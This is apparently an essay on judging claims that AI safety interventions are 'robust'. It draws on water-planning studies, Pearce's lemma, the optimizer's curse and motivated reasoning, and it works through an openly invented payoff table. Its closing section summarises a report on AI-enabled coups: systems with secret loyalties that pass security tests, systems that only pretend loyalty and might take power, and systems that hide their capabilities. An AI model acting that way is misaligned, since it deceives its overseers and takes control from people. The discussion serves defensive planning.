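Planners of water supplies and flood defences have compared these measures on the same decisions. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared two measures based on regret with two based on satisficing for a regional water system in North Carolina. The utilities there could restrict demand, transfer water to one another, save money for droughts or buy insurance. The study found that the choice of measure led to substantially different plans, though the two regret measures tended to agree with each other.

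*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, a set of slides by Reed and Herman (2016) on the same work, lists the utilities' requirements: reliability above 99%, restrictions in fewer than 20% of years, and worst-case costs below a limit. Of the four measures, only a satisficing measure with several requirements selected a plan that met all of these. This is some evidence for satisficing when people know what they need, but weak evidence that it is better in general, because that measure scored plans on whether they met the same kind of requirements that Reed and Herman used to judge the result.

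McPhail and colleagues also describe work by Giuliani and Castelletti on Lake Como in Italy, where the operator has to store water for irrigation without flooding the shore. Giuliani and Castelletti compared five classic rules, including minimax regret and the worst-case rule. They concluded that analysts who use a rule that doesn't match the operator's preferences can underestimate how well the system will perform.

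The largest of these comparisons is McPhail and colleagues' own, which covers three cases:

- 72 plans for southern Adelaide's water supply, in 125 scenarios of future rainfall;
- 19 policies for operating Lake Como, in 28 climate scenarios;
- 11 long-term plans for flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine, in 3,000 scenarios.

They ranked the options with ten measures and calculated, for every two measures, the percentage of option pairs that were in the same order in both rankings. Identical rankings score 100%, reversed rankings score 0%, and two unrelated rankings without ties would score about 50%.

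| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como floods | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average performance and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Largest regret and shortfall below own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

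Average performance and largest regret gave nearly the same ranking every time, although only the first needs an assumption about probabilities. The low figure for worst case and largest regret in Adelaide is mostly due to ties, because many plans had zero reliability in their worst scenario and the worst-case rule couldn't separate them.

The 6% for irrigation at Lake Como is close to a complete reversal. The last measure in the table adds up how far an option falls below its own median in the worse half of the scenarios, so it rewards consistency rather than high performance. A policy that always delivers little water can do well on it. The measures therefore disagree partly because people mean different things by "robust", and more data about the lake wouldn't resolve that.

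Satisficing is missing from this comparison, so the high figures don't tell us how often it agrees with the other measures.

*Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of finding options. Planners often work out the best option for each scenario separately and then test all of those options in every scenario. They can instead search directly for an option that scores well on a robustness measure. Huang and colleagues tried both approaches with six measures, on Lake Como and on a proposed dam in northern Australia. At the dam, the choice of approach made little difference when the scenarios were similar, but when they were diverse, the direct search found policies that were much better at keeping enough water in store. At Lake Como, the direct search did better on two of the three goals but worse on the third.

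The climate study in the previous section took the first approach. A list of AI safety projects could likewise lack options that do well overall if each proposal comes from people who are confident about one level of alignment difficulty. A funder who wants a project that does well overall may have to commission it.

### What carries over to AI safety

McPhail and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, begins with a model of the system that calculates how each option performs in each scenario. An analyst can add a drier decade to the model for Adelaide and calculate how many years of shortage follow under each plan. AI strategy mostly lacks such models. Nobody can enter a grant for audits and a level of alignment difficulty into a tested simulation and get a payoff of 3. People have to estimate the payoff, and if one person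 estimated 3,000 payoffs, the same mistaken assumption could affect all of them.

The method's search for failures suffers most from the lack of a simulation. A simulation can reveal a combination of conditions its builders had not thought of, while a group filling in a table by hand will mainly find failures that someone in the group can already imagine. In this respect, AI strategy resembles the older practice of scenario planning. Mogensen and Thorstad note that a leading scenario planner recommended using only two or three scenarios to keep the work manageable.

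The high rates of agreement may not carry over to AI safety either. In the payoff table, average payoff and largest regret put only three of the six pairs of interventions in the same order, compared with 89 to 100% of pairs in the water cases. The table is invented, so it can't show how often the measures would disagree about real projects. But the projects in it that do best when alignment is easy do poorly when it is hard, which makes disagreement likely. To the extent that real projects follow the same pattern, the choice of measure will matter more for AI safety than it did for most of these water plans.

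Thresholds are also harder to justify in AI safety. A water utility knows how much its customers need, but no particular payoff is obviously enough for an AI safety project. Someone who calls audits robust in this sense should therefore give the range of thresholds for which audits rank first. In the payoff table, that range is anything above 0 and up to 3.

In *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016), Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt recommend using several measures, which a funder can do without a simulation. If the measures agree, the funder doesn't need to choose among them. If they disagree, McPhail and colleagues (2021) advise using judgement, and accept that the analyst may be unable to say which option is most robust.

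Planners have also learned to check which uncertainties matter. In the North Carolina case, demand growth affected success more than rainfall and river flow did, so an analysis that varied only the climate could have missed the main cause of failure. The payoff table varies only the difficulty of alignment, but the value of audits may depend more on whether dangerous systems show warning signs, or on whether governments act on what auditors report. A funder can estimate payoffs for those possibilities before choosing scenarios.

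## What a robust intervention costs in forgone alternatives

Outside audits have done well on most of the measures so far, but a funder can still lose by choosing them, because the same money can't be spent on anything else. The opportunity cost of audits is the value of the best alternative the funder gives up, and comparing audits only with doing nothing leaves it out.

In most comparisons so far, one intervention received the whole budget, but many funders can divide their money. In the earlier split, 60% went to safeguards against seizure of power and 40% to readiness to halt development. If returns are constant, 40% of the money produces 40% of the payoff, whether good or bad.

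| Use of the budget | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% on safeguards | 5.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 40% on readiness to halt | −1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Both together | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 100% on outside audits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mixture beats audits in every scenario, so a funder can prefer it without any view about how hard alignment is. Anyone who funds audits gives up at least 1.2, which is 40% of what the audits achieve. This is a more serious objection to audits than their regrets of 6, 7 and 9, because the funder can choose the mixture today. The regrets compare audits with the project that turns out to be best, which nobody can identify in advance: safeguards at 9 if alignment is easy, training methods at 10 in the middle scenario and readiness to halt at 12 if alignment is hard.

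Once the mixture is on the list, it replaces audits as the best option on the measures that favoured them. Its expected value is at least 4.2 whatever probabilities the scenarios have, its largest regret is 7.2, and it reaches every threshold that audits reach. Any split that gives safeguards more than half but less than three quarters of the money beats audits in all three scenarios.

Readiness to halt does harm by itself if alignment is easy. A funder who examined each proposal separately and rejected any that could do harm would reject it, and so could not build the mixture. Nothing else in the table can replace it, because if alignment is hard, safeguards add nothing and training methods score −4. Within the mixture, the safeguards' gain of 5.4 in the easy scenario outweighs its loss of 1.2. A funder who wants robustness should therefore test the budget as a whole, and can accept individual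 projects that would fail the test.

### Pearce's lemma

The example illustrates a general result from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others do. According to Pearce's lemma, an option is best under no probability assignment exactly when some mixture of the other options strictly dominates it. "Best" here includes ties. In symbols, option *a* is never best if and only if there are shares *w*(*b*), none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

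Σ *w*(*b*) × *v*(*b*, *s*) > *v*(*a*, *s*) in every scenario *s*,

where the sum runs over the other options *b*. The lemma takes its name from David Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984). Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, jokes that Pearce discovered it for the last time, as Columbus did America, because Abraham Wald had proved a related theorem in the 1940s.

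If a mixture of interventions does better than audits in every scenario, it has a higher expected value than audits whatever the probabilities of the scenarios. The mixture's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of the interventions in it, so at least one of them must also have a higher expected value than audits. Which one may depend on the probabilities.

The other direction is more surprising. If an intervention is not best under any set of probabilities, a single mixture of the others beats it in every scenario. Long (2024) explains this in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* with a drawing that works well for two scenarios. With the middle scenario left out, the horizontal axis shows the probability that alignment is hard, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis shows expected value, so each intervention is a straight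 line. Safeguards fall from 9 to 0, readiness to halt rises from −3 to 12, and audits stay level at 3.

The highest line at each point on the axis shows the best intervention. Safeguards are best to the left of a 50% chance of hard alignment, and readiness to halt is best to the right. At 50%, both are worth 4.5. The line for audits is always below the higher of the other two, so audits are not the best choice at any probability.

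The payoff of any mixture of safeguards and readiness to halt is also a straight line through the crossing point, since both options are worth 4.5 there. Changing the shares changes the line's slope. With 62.5% of the budget on safeguards, the line is level, so the mixture is worth 4.5 whether alignment is easy or hard. If the option under test had a sloping line, we could first subtract its payoffs from those of every option, which would make its own line level at zero, and then adjust the shares of a mixture in the same way.

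With three scenarios the lines become flat surfaces above a triangle, which are harder to picture, so Battigalli's proof relies on a theorem by John von Neumann. The theorem can be applied to a game between a defender and a critic of audits. The defender chooses the scenario probabilities that make the best rival's lead over audits as small as possible. The critic chooses the mixture whose smallest lead over audits in any scenario is as large as possible. Von Neumann's theorem implies that these two leads are equal. If audits are never best, the defender cannot reduce the lead to zero, so the critic has a mixture that beats audits in every scenario.

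For the payoff table, both leads are about 1.37. The probabilities most favorable to audits are about 20%, 51% and 29% for easy, middle and hard alignment. Even then, the other three interventions are each worth about 4.37, compared with 3 for audits. Audits would have to score about 4.4 in every scenario, nearly 50% more, for any view about alignment difficulty to make them the best choice.

Long also proves that the winning mixture never needs more options than there are scenarios. A funder who uses all ten of Martin's levels would need to mix at most ten projects to beat an option that is never best, no matter how many proposals there were.

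The lemma doesn't guarantee that the loss is large. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 for certain. It has the highest worst-case expected value of the six options, and maximality permits it. Another option pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing at random between these two, with a 20% chance of the former and an 80% chance of the latter, pays 2.4 on average whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes suggests that the certain payment should perhaps not count as optimal, but it pays only 0.05 less than the random choice. A funder might reasonably accept a loss that small to avoid managing two projects.

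### Neglected projects

Chris Olah's rule of supporting neglected methods leads to different choices from a preference for work that helps everywhere. As Martin reports it in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, the rule supports a method that reduces risk in at least one scenario and lies past the "present margin of safety research", where nobody else would work on it. A funder who wants work that helps everywhere checks each scenario for harm and ignores what others fund.

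Neglect can make a specialised project worth more because the first people to work on a problem usually find the best opportunities. Suppose many funders accept only projects that help in every scenario. They all fund audits, until another budget spent on audits adds only 1 in each scenario instead of 3. None of them funds readiness to halt, so its payoffs are unchanged. If we leave out the middle scenario again, readiness to halt now beats audits when the chance of hard alignment is above about 27%, down from 40%.

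A specialised project can also be more valuable than a robust one because it concentrates on scenarios where effort makes the most difference, which *Different senses of alignment by default* calls "affectable worlds". Suppose a research programme multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. If the probability of success starts at 50%, it rises to 60%. If it starts at 1% or 99%, the programme adds less than half a percentage point. Work that helps a little in all three cases could easily do less good overall than work designed for the 50% case.

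Some proposals for organising research spread effort across scenarios without requiring each project to help in all of them. *Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment* recommends that people work on different solutions, because solutions break at different levels of difficulty. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company aims to develop a mix of research that covers a wide range of scenarios.

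But people may have neglected a project because they expect it to do harm. The forced worldwide halt from the discussion of regret reduces the risk if alignment is hard, and it meets both of Olah's conditions if nobody else would fund it. With payoffs of −30, −20 and 20, it beats readiness to halt only if the chance of hard alignment is above 74%. Martin was unsure that Olah's rule was the right response to uncertainty. In a footnote, he suggested estimating each project's expected benefit, counting the harm from systems that merely appear safe and the resources the project takes from other solutions.

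### When audits would be worth the money

Pearce's lemma implies that no belief about alignment difficulty can justify spending the whole budget on audits, provided the payoffs in the table are right, returns are constant and the funder wants the highest expected value. Someone who still wants to spend it all on audits has to reject at least one of those assumptions.

Returns probably diminish. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argues that 500 alignment researchers would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would. Diminishing returns alone usually strengthen the case for dividing the money, since the first part of a project's budget achieves more than its share of the results. They favour audits if other funders have already taken the best opportunities in the specialised projects but none of those in audits. For that to happen,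 new money spent on the other three interventions would have to achieve less than about 69% of the payoffs in the table, while audits still achieved all of theirs. Even then, audits might deserve only part of the budget.

Some projects achieve nothing without full funding. A treaty with no inspectors, for example, may be no better than no treaty. If readiness to halt needs more than half the budget, the rest cannot buy enough safeguards to do better than audits in the easy scenario. If safeguards need more than three quarters of it, too little remains for the hard scenario. In either case, the 60/40 split would not work.

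The funder could still choose one project at random, with a 60% chance of safeguards, and get the same payoffs on average. But if alignment is easy, this lottery has a 40% chance of losing 3, and a cautious funder might prefer a certain gain. *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) shows how caution can make a safe option best under some beliefs, even if it would never be best without caution. In its example, each of two bets pays 1 in one state and nothing in the other, while a safe action pays one third in both. Someone who wants the highest average payoff never takes the safe action. Someone who values money by its square root would take it if the states were equally likely, because the square root of one third is about 0.58 and each bet is worth 0.5.

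To prefer audits for this reason, the funder in our example would have to treat a loss as at least five times as important as a gain of the same size. That is very cautious, though perhaps not absurd for someone who thinks a badly handled halt would discredit later safety work. If the funder can divide the budget, caution is no reason to choose audits, because dividing it is certain to do better in every scenario.

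A donor who can afford only one project and chooses readiness to halt cannot count on anyone else to fund the safeguards. If nobody does, nothing offsets the harm the donation does in the easy scenario. But payoffs in the example are additive, so the donation contributes the same amount whatever others do. For any probabilities, at least one of the specialised projects still has a higher expected value than audits.

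Audits are the right choice for this donor if they insist on doing some good in every scenario, even if that means doing less good on average. Audits could also be right if the specialised projects depend on each other. For instance, legal powers to stop AI development might help a small group seize control if no safeguards limited their use. For this dependence to make audits the right choice, safeguards and readiness to halt would each have to lose about a third of their value when funded alone.

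The estimates for the specialised projects may also be too high. The payoffs of 9 for safeguards and 12 for readiness to halt are the highest in their scenarios, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is more likely than the rest to be an overestimate. If the true gains from both projects were about 22% smaller, with the harm unchanged, the 60/40 split would no longer beat audits in the easy scenario. Other splits would still beat audits in every scenario until the gains were about 30% smaller. These reductions would favour audits only if the estimate for audits were more accurate than the others, because the mixture still beats audits if all the figures are too high by the same proportion.

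It isn't obvious that the estimate for audits is more accurate. Their score of 3 in the hard scenario could be the earlier average of 8 with warning signs and −2 without. If warning signs appear in more than 80% of hard cases, the average rises above 6, and no mixture of the other interventions beats audits in every scenario. For example, if easy and hard alignment are equally likely and warning signs are certain, audits are worth 5.5, while safeguards and readiness to halt are worth 4.5 each, assuming their payoffs don't depend on warning signs. A funder who makes this case is betting that dangerous systems will show warning signs, and is no longer claiming that audits help in every scenario.

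## When a claim of robustness is motivated reasoning

Someone who calls a favourite project robust may have compared it with its rivals in every scenario and found that it does well, or they may have decided to support it first and looked for an argument afterwards. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which happened.

Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) opens with Oliver arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor answers that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis thinks she should be suspicious, because what is best for one aim is usually not best for another. A funder who hears that one project is the best choice whether alignment is easy or hard has the same reason to be suspicious.

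### Why one option rarely wins twice

Lewis imagines a scatter plot in which each point is an option, with the horizontal axis showing how well it serves one aim and the vertical axis how well it serves another. If the aims are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud. If they are perfectly correlated, the points lie on a straight line and the same option is best for both. Most pairs of aims fall between these extremes, which Lewis calls weak convergence, and the points form an ellipse. The option that is best for the first aim is then probably good for the second, but it is usually not the best, because the end of an ellipse is rounded.

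The best option for one aim may not be the best for a second, partly because of chance. Many options are almost as good as the winner on the first aim, and one of them will probably do better on the other things that matter for the second. A fast serve helps in tennis, but the fastest servers are not the best players. Trade-offs are another cause. People who can run fast can generally also throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other.

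Suppose there are ten options and three unrelated rankings. Whichever option tops the first ranking has a 1 in 10 chance of topping each of the other two, so the chance that one option tops all three is 1 in 100. If an advocate chose a favourite before anyone made the rankings, the chance that that favourite tops all three is 1 in 1,000.

These figures are higher when the rankings are correlated. Suppose each ranking has a 50% chance of ordering the options exactly by quality and is otherwise random. The best option then tops any one ranking with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and all three with probability 0.55³, or about 17%. If each ranking instead has an 80% chance of following quality, the probability that the best option tops all three is about 55%.

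That model favours the advocate, because a ranking that follows quality ranks even the top option correctly. In Lewis's ellipse, other factors disturb every ranking, including the order at the top. If scores are normally distributed and there are only two options, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that the same option wins both rankings from 1/2 to 2/3. As the number of options grows, that chance falls towards zero unless the correlation is perfect. Lewis adds that the same option winning both rankings is less surprising when a few options are far ahead of the rest.

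He thinks that the main causes effective altruists support are weakly but positively correlated, since what helps with global poverty is broadly good for the far future. A project's value if alignment is easy may not be positively correlated with its value if alignment is hard. In the payoff table, the correlation between the four interventions' payoffs in the two scenarios is about −0.65. The table's numbers are invented, but they follow Martin's argument that difficulty changes which projects are worth funding. If Martin is right, a project that is best in both scenarios would be even more surprising than Oliver's opera.

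### Best everywhere, or better than nothing everywhere

The claim that a project beats doing nothing in every scenario is much less surprising. Suppose each of ten projects has an independent 80% chance of helping in each of three scenarios. Each project then has a 51% chance of helping in all three, so about five of the ten will. It isn't suspicious for an advocate to say that audits would do some good however hard alignment is, unless they conclude from this that audits are the best use of the money. That conclusion ignores what else the money could fund.

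Lewis makes the same distinction about veganism. He distrusts the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. He finds it much more believable that the diet is best for animals, generally better than diets with meat for the environment and health, and worse for taste.

A commenter on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* objected that veganism is a large class of diets, which could include one that is best for animals and a different one that is best for the environment. Lewis agreed that this makes it less surprising for veganism to be best for both, but replied that vegan diets are a minority of possible diets, so it is still odd if they keep turning out best as the list of aims grows.

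"Outside audits" also names a class of interventions. An audit designed to catch careless mistakes might be valuable if alignment is easy, and one designed to expose deliberate deception might be valuable if alignment is hard. Anyone who claims both benefits for audits needs to show that one budget can pay for both designs.

### Where an advocate has room to choose

To make his case, Oliver has to argue that opera improves welfare. Someone defending a project as robust has more freedom. "Robust" has no fixed scenarios, baseline, measure or threshold, so they can choose these themselves, and they can also decide when to stop looking for harms.

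If each of these five choices has two defensible options, there are 32 ways to make the case. If each way had an independent 10% chance of putting a given project first, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 97%. The real figure is lower because the 32 versions overlap, but an advocate who tries several and reports the most favourable can make an ordinary project look exceptional without stating anything false.

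The choice of scenarios alone can determine the result, as it did when two extreme scenarios set the recommended electricity capacity for Great Britain. Nothing suggests that anyone chose those two to get a particular answer, but the case shows how much someone who wanted one could influence the result by choosing the scenarios.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argues that some safety research requires the most capable models, and therefore an organisation that can work with them and prioritises safety. The strength of this argument depends on the baseline. It is strong if other companies would build equally capable models just as soon without Anthropic, and weaker if Anthropic's models make its rivals hurry. A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested adding a cruder claim to the list of suspicious cases, namely that building massive language models advances capabilities and is also the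 best thing for safety. Anthropic's claim is narrower, because a model can be necessary for some research without being the best way to spend money on safety.

An advocate can change the measure by switching between "best" and "better than usual", as in the two claims about veganism. The threshold matters just as much, since raising it slightly can move audits from first place to last.

In most of Lewis's own examples, people stop investigating too soon. Some supporters of global poverty charities come to accept that the far future matters most, then argue that these charities are still the best choice because their benefits are robust and direct work on the future is speculative. Lewis points out that poverty relief's effect on the far future is speculative too. The supporters would have to show that it is less speculative than direct work, and he finds that they usually stop before trying.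 He says the same about supporters of animal welfare charities, and admits that he once made such arguments for global poverty charities himself.

### Experiments on policy judgement

Experiments show that people read policy evidence less accurately when the correct answer conflicts with their views. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave American adults a table of results in which the raw counts suggested one conclusion and the proportions supported the opposite. They told some people that the table described a skin cream, and others that it described a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On the handgun ban, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so they disagreed with each other more than less numerate people did. Later replications have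 given mixed results on whether numerate people are more biased.

Policymakers are also prone to motivated reasoning. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments in which the prior attitudes of 954 Danish politicians biased how they interpreted information. More evidence strengthened this effect, although the researchers had expected the opposite. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found a similar bias among staff of the World Bank and the British aid ministry. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues appeared to reduce some of the biases studied.

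None of these experiments involved AI safety funders, and their subjects' views were mostly about party politics. But each table had a correct answer that anyone could calculate. Estimates of how much an audit would achieve if alignment is hard can't be checked this way, so a preference has more room to influence them.

### Overrating without a motive

A funder can overrate a project without favouring it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value, without adjusting the estimates, should expect to be disappointed. This happens even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. An option can rank first because it is good or because someone overestimated it, so overestimates are more common among top-ranked options than among the rest.

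Suppose three options are worth exactly 0, and independent estimates of their values have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With ten such options it will be 1.54, according to Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. This overestimate is smaller when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting figures in their original paper, put the expected overestimate for three options at 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart and at 0.21 if they are two apart. The chance of picking the best option is 33% when the three are equal, 73% when they are one standard deviation apart, and 92% when they are two apart.

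The blogger titotal simulated a larger case in *The best cause will disappoint you*, with 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The estimate for the top-ranked charity was typically about 50 lives too high, or about 25%, but that charity was still the right choice slightly more than half the time.

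*The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the "curse" is excessive optimism, not bad decisions. That is true when all the estimates are equally reliable, because correcting for the optimism lowers them all by the same proportion and doesn't change their order. When reliability varies, the choice can be wrong too. In titotal's example, half the charities were "speculative". Their estimates had errors four times as large, but the charities were no better or worse on average. A speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time, though it usually wasn't the best. Funding the best of the other charities instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

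Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis. In titotal's version, the weight on the new estimate is

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²),

and the rest of the weight goes on the prior expectation, which is 0 in the simulation. The weight is 0.8 for an ordinary charity and 0.2 for a speculative one, so a speculative charity has to score four times as high to draw level. In the payoff table, readiness to halt scores 12 if alignment is hard and audits score 3. With these weights and a prior expectation of 0, both would come down to 2.4. That comparison assumes that the estimate for audits is the more reliable of the two, which their advocates would need to show.

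The correction is difficult to apply outside a simulation. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that it works for organisations with many records comparing past estimates with measured results, which most philanthropists lack. GiveWell makes no general correction for the curse, according to titotal, but it does discount some doubtful findings. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

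### When the score measures robustness

People can still overvalue an intervention when they choose it for its robustness. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that people overvalue an uncertain option when they choose it because its estimate passes a positive threshold, even if they never look for the highest estimate.

Suppose ten projects are worth 0 in all three alignment scenarios, and each estimate of a project's value in a scenario has an independent error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each project then has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing to help in all three. The chance that at least one project appears to is 74% with ten projects and 93% with twenty. A funder who searches many proposals for one that "helps in every scenario" will therefore probably find one even if none of them does any good.

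Scoring each project by its worst case offsets much of the upward bias that comes from selecting the highest score. If the errors again have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of three independent estimates is too low by 0.85 on average. With ten worthless projects, the highest worst-case score is typically about 0.24, while the highest estimate in a single scenario is typically about 1.5.

The protection depends on the errors being independent across scenarios, which is doubtful when one person fills in the whole row. Someone who overrates auditors' skill will probably overrate audits whether alignment is easy or hard. If the error is the same in all three scenarios, taking the lowest estimate removes none of it, and the winning worst-case score is again about 1.5. A payoff of 3 in every scenario could therefore reflect a single optimistic assumption that raised all three estimates.

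*Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, proposes robust satisficing as a possible answer to the curse, because the Bayesian correction needs probability distributions that people may not have. Satisficing doesn't need those distributions, but Marks's result means the estimates for whatever it selects will still tend to be too high.

Good data on familiar cases may not prevent overestimates of an intervention's benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, yet the large benefit it predicts for the chosen treatment does not exist. The model is wrong where data are sparse, and choosing the treatment with the highest predicted benefit favors those cases. Estimates of how well an intervention would work if alignment is hard have a similar problem,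 because all the evidence comes from systems that people can still control.

### Replies to Lewis

Some effective altruists think their movement gives Lewis's essay far too much weight. One critic calls it speculative and points to projects that do seem to serve several aims. One of the best climate charities also appears to be among the best at reducing air pollution, and meat grown from cells could reduce both animal suffering and emissions.

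A defender of the essay answered that these projects help with both aims but are not the best for both. Replacing coal with gas reduces air pollution by a factor of about 15 but carbon emissions by a factor of only about 2. Taking sulphur out of diesel greatly improves air quality but does little for the climate. Someone developing meat substitutes would probably start with chicken if the aim were to reduce animal suffering, and with beef if it were to reduce emissions.

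The critic then conceded that the best project for one aim is very unlikely to be the best for another, but still argued that a project well proven for one aim may be the better bet for both if every direct attempt at the second is guesswork. Lewis allows for this, saying that it is better to judge by results on a related aim if those results correlate more closely with true success than direct estimates do.

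For a funder of AI safety, the dispute is therefore about how well success in the easy scenario predicts success in the hard one. Direct estimates for the hard scenario are poor. But if different projects suit the two scenarios, as Martin argues, a good record against careless mistakes is weak evidence of success against deceptive systems, and may even be a reason not to fund a project that gives false assurance.

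Another reply is that several benefits can follow from one cause. A commenter on Lewis's essay recalled an argument that meat is bad for animals, land, water and the climate for the same reason, that animals evolved to survive and not to be efficient sources of food. Plants can then be better on all four counts without coincidence. The argument doesn't extend to health or taste, the benefits Lewis doubted most. Someone who claims an AI project is robust could likewise try to name one mechanism that would make it work in every scenario, then look for a scenario where that mechanism fails.

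Even a justified suspicion of bias doesn't refute an argument. Lewis says that Oliver could be biased and still be right, so rejecting his claim only because of his motives would be a fallacy. A listener can still give less weight to evidence that a partisan has selected. Lewis advises Eleanor to keep talking to Oliver, partly because she may be wrong about him and he may know things she doesn't. Accusing him of bias is unlikely to settle anything, since he can easily accuse her in return.

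Someone may also look biased only because of their job. A commenter who was running Giving What We Can at the time, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities, wrote that people regularly asked her to defend the view that poverty was the most important cause. They assumed she held that view, but she was deeply uncertain. She added that people who are always asked to argue one side may end up believing it.

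### Checking a claim

A funder can test a claim of robustness without knowing the advocate's motives. The simplest test is to ask the advocate to name a scenario in which the project does worse than a rival or than doing nothing. An advocate who can't name one probably hasn't looked for long. An advocate of audits, for example, should be able to say that audits do harm if dangerous systems show no warning signs, and that they fall 7 short of training methods in the middle scenario.

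Writing down the scenarios, baseline, measure and threshold before anyone estimates a payoff removes most of the 32 versions of the case. An advocate can still choose a favourable list at the start, so opponents should be able to add scenarios too. They could abuse this by inventing a scenario in which any project would fail. Requiring a known mechanism for the harm, as suggested earlier, would exclude most such scenarios.

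The funder should then compare the project with the best specialised rival in each scenario, and with a mixture of those rivals. Audits would do worse than such a mixture. New estimates of the winner's payoffs, made by people who don't know which project ranked first, would reduce the optimizer's curse but would not correct an assumption that the new and original estimators share.

Lewis suggests another sign, which is that a researcher's priorities stay the same after their beliefs change. If a researcher comes to believe that alignment is much harder than they thought, their ranking of projects should usually change. If they still support the same project but for new reasons, they should ask whether they would have designed it that way for the hard scenario. An audit programme designed to find careless mistakes would probably need different tests, and perhaps different auditors, to detect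 a system that deliberately hides what it can do.

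## Four proposed interventions put to the tests

Real proposals have no payoff tables, so a funder has to test them with arguments and the little evidence that exists. The four proposals here are safeguards against a seizure of power, AI tools for group reasoning, outside audits, and the ability to slow AI development. Three resemble rows of the invented table but differ from those rows in ways that change the results.

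### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Anyone who tries to seize a country needs other people's help, so soldiers or officials can stop a coup by refusing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, and these systems would pass security tests and later help with a coup. A few people could also keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and strategy to themselves.

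Forethought proposes rules, technical measures to enforce them, and ways of spreading power among more people. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. To enforce them, independent auditors would search models for hidden objectives, and companies would have to secure their systems even against their own executives. To spread power, developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, and governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier.

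According to Forethought, the danger exists whether or not people can align AI. If they can, they might align it to one person. If they fail without noticing, a leader might attempt a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal, and which might later take power for themselves. Only obviously misaligned AI would deter a would-be dictator.

This is a reason to expect safeguards to do better in the hard scenario than the invented payoff of 0, which assumed that nobody could make the systems obey. A leader staging a coup would have to give AI control of weapons and remove the people who might have supervised it, so preventing the coup also denies a deceptive system that opportunity. Some safeguards would help even if nobody attempted a coup. For example, an audit for hidden objectives could find one that arose by accident in training as well as one that a person inserted.

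The main danger comes from spreading power. Suppose a halt works only if every developer capable of building a dangerous system complies, and each has an independent 90% chance of complying. The halt then holds 90% of the time with one developer, but only about 59% of the time with five. Forethought advises against centralising AI development in a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, but concedes that doing so could reduce racing, allow more investment in safety and improve security.

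Spreading the power to refuse has the opposite effect. If three bodies can each block a dangerous system, and each has an independent 50% chance of recognising the danger, the chance that at least one will block it is 87.5%. Forethought wants contracts between companies and governments to give both sides a veto over particularly dangerous projects. A funder can support such vetoes without trying to increase the number of developers.

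Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising AGI development would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though it describes this conclusion as very uncertain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) It therefore favours interventions that are "robustly good" whether there is one project or several. This is robustness across a different list of scenarios, which leaves out alignment difficulty.

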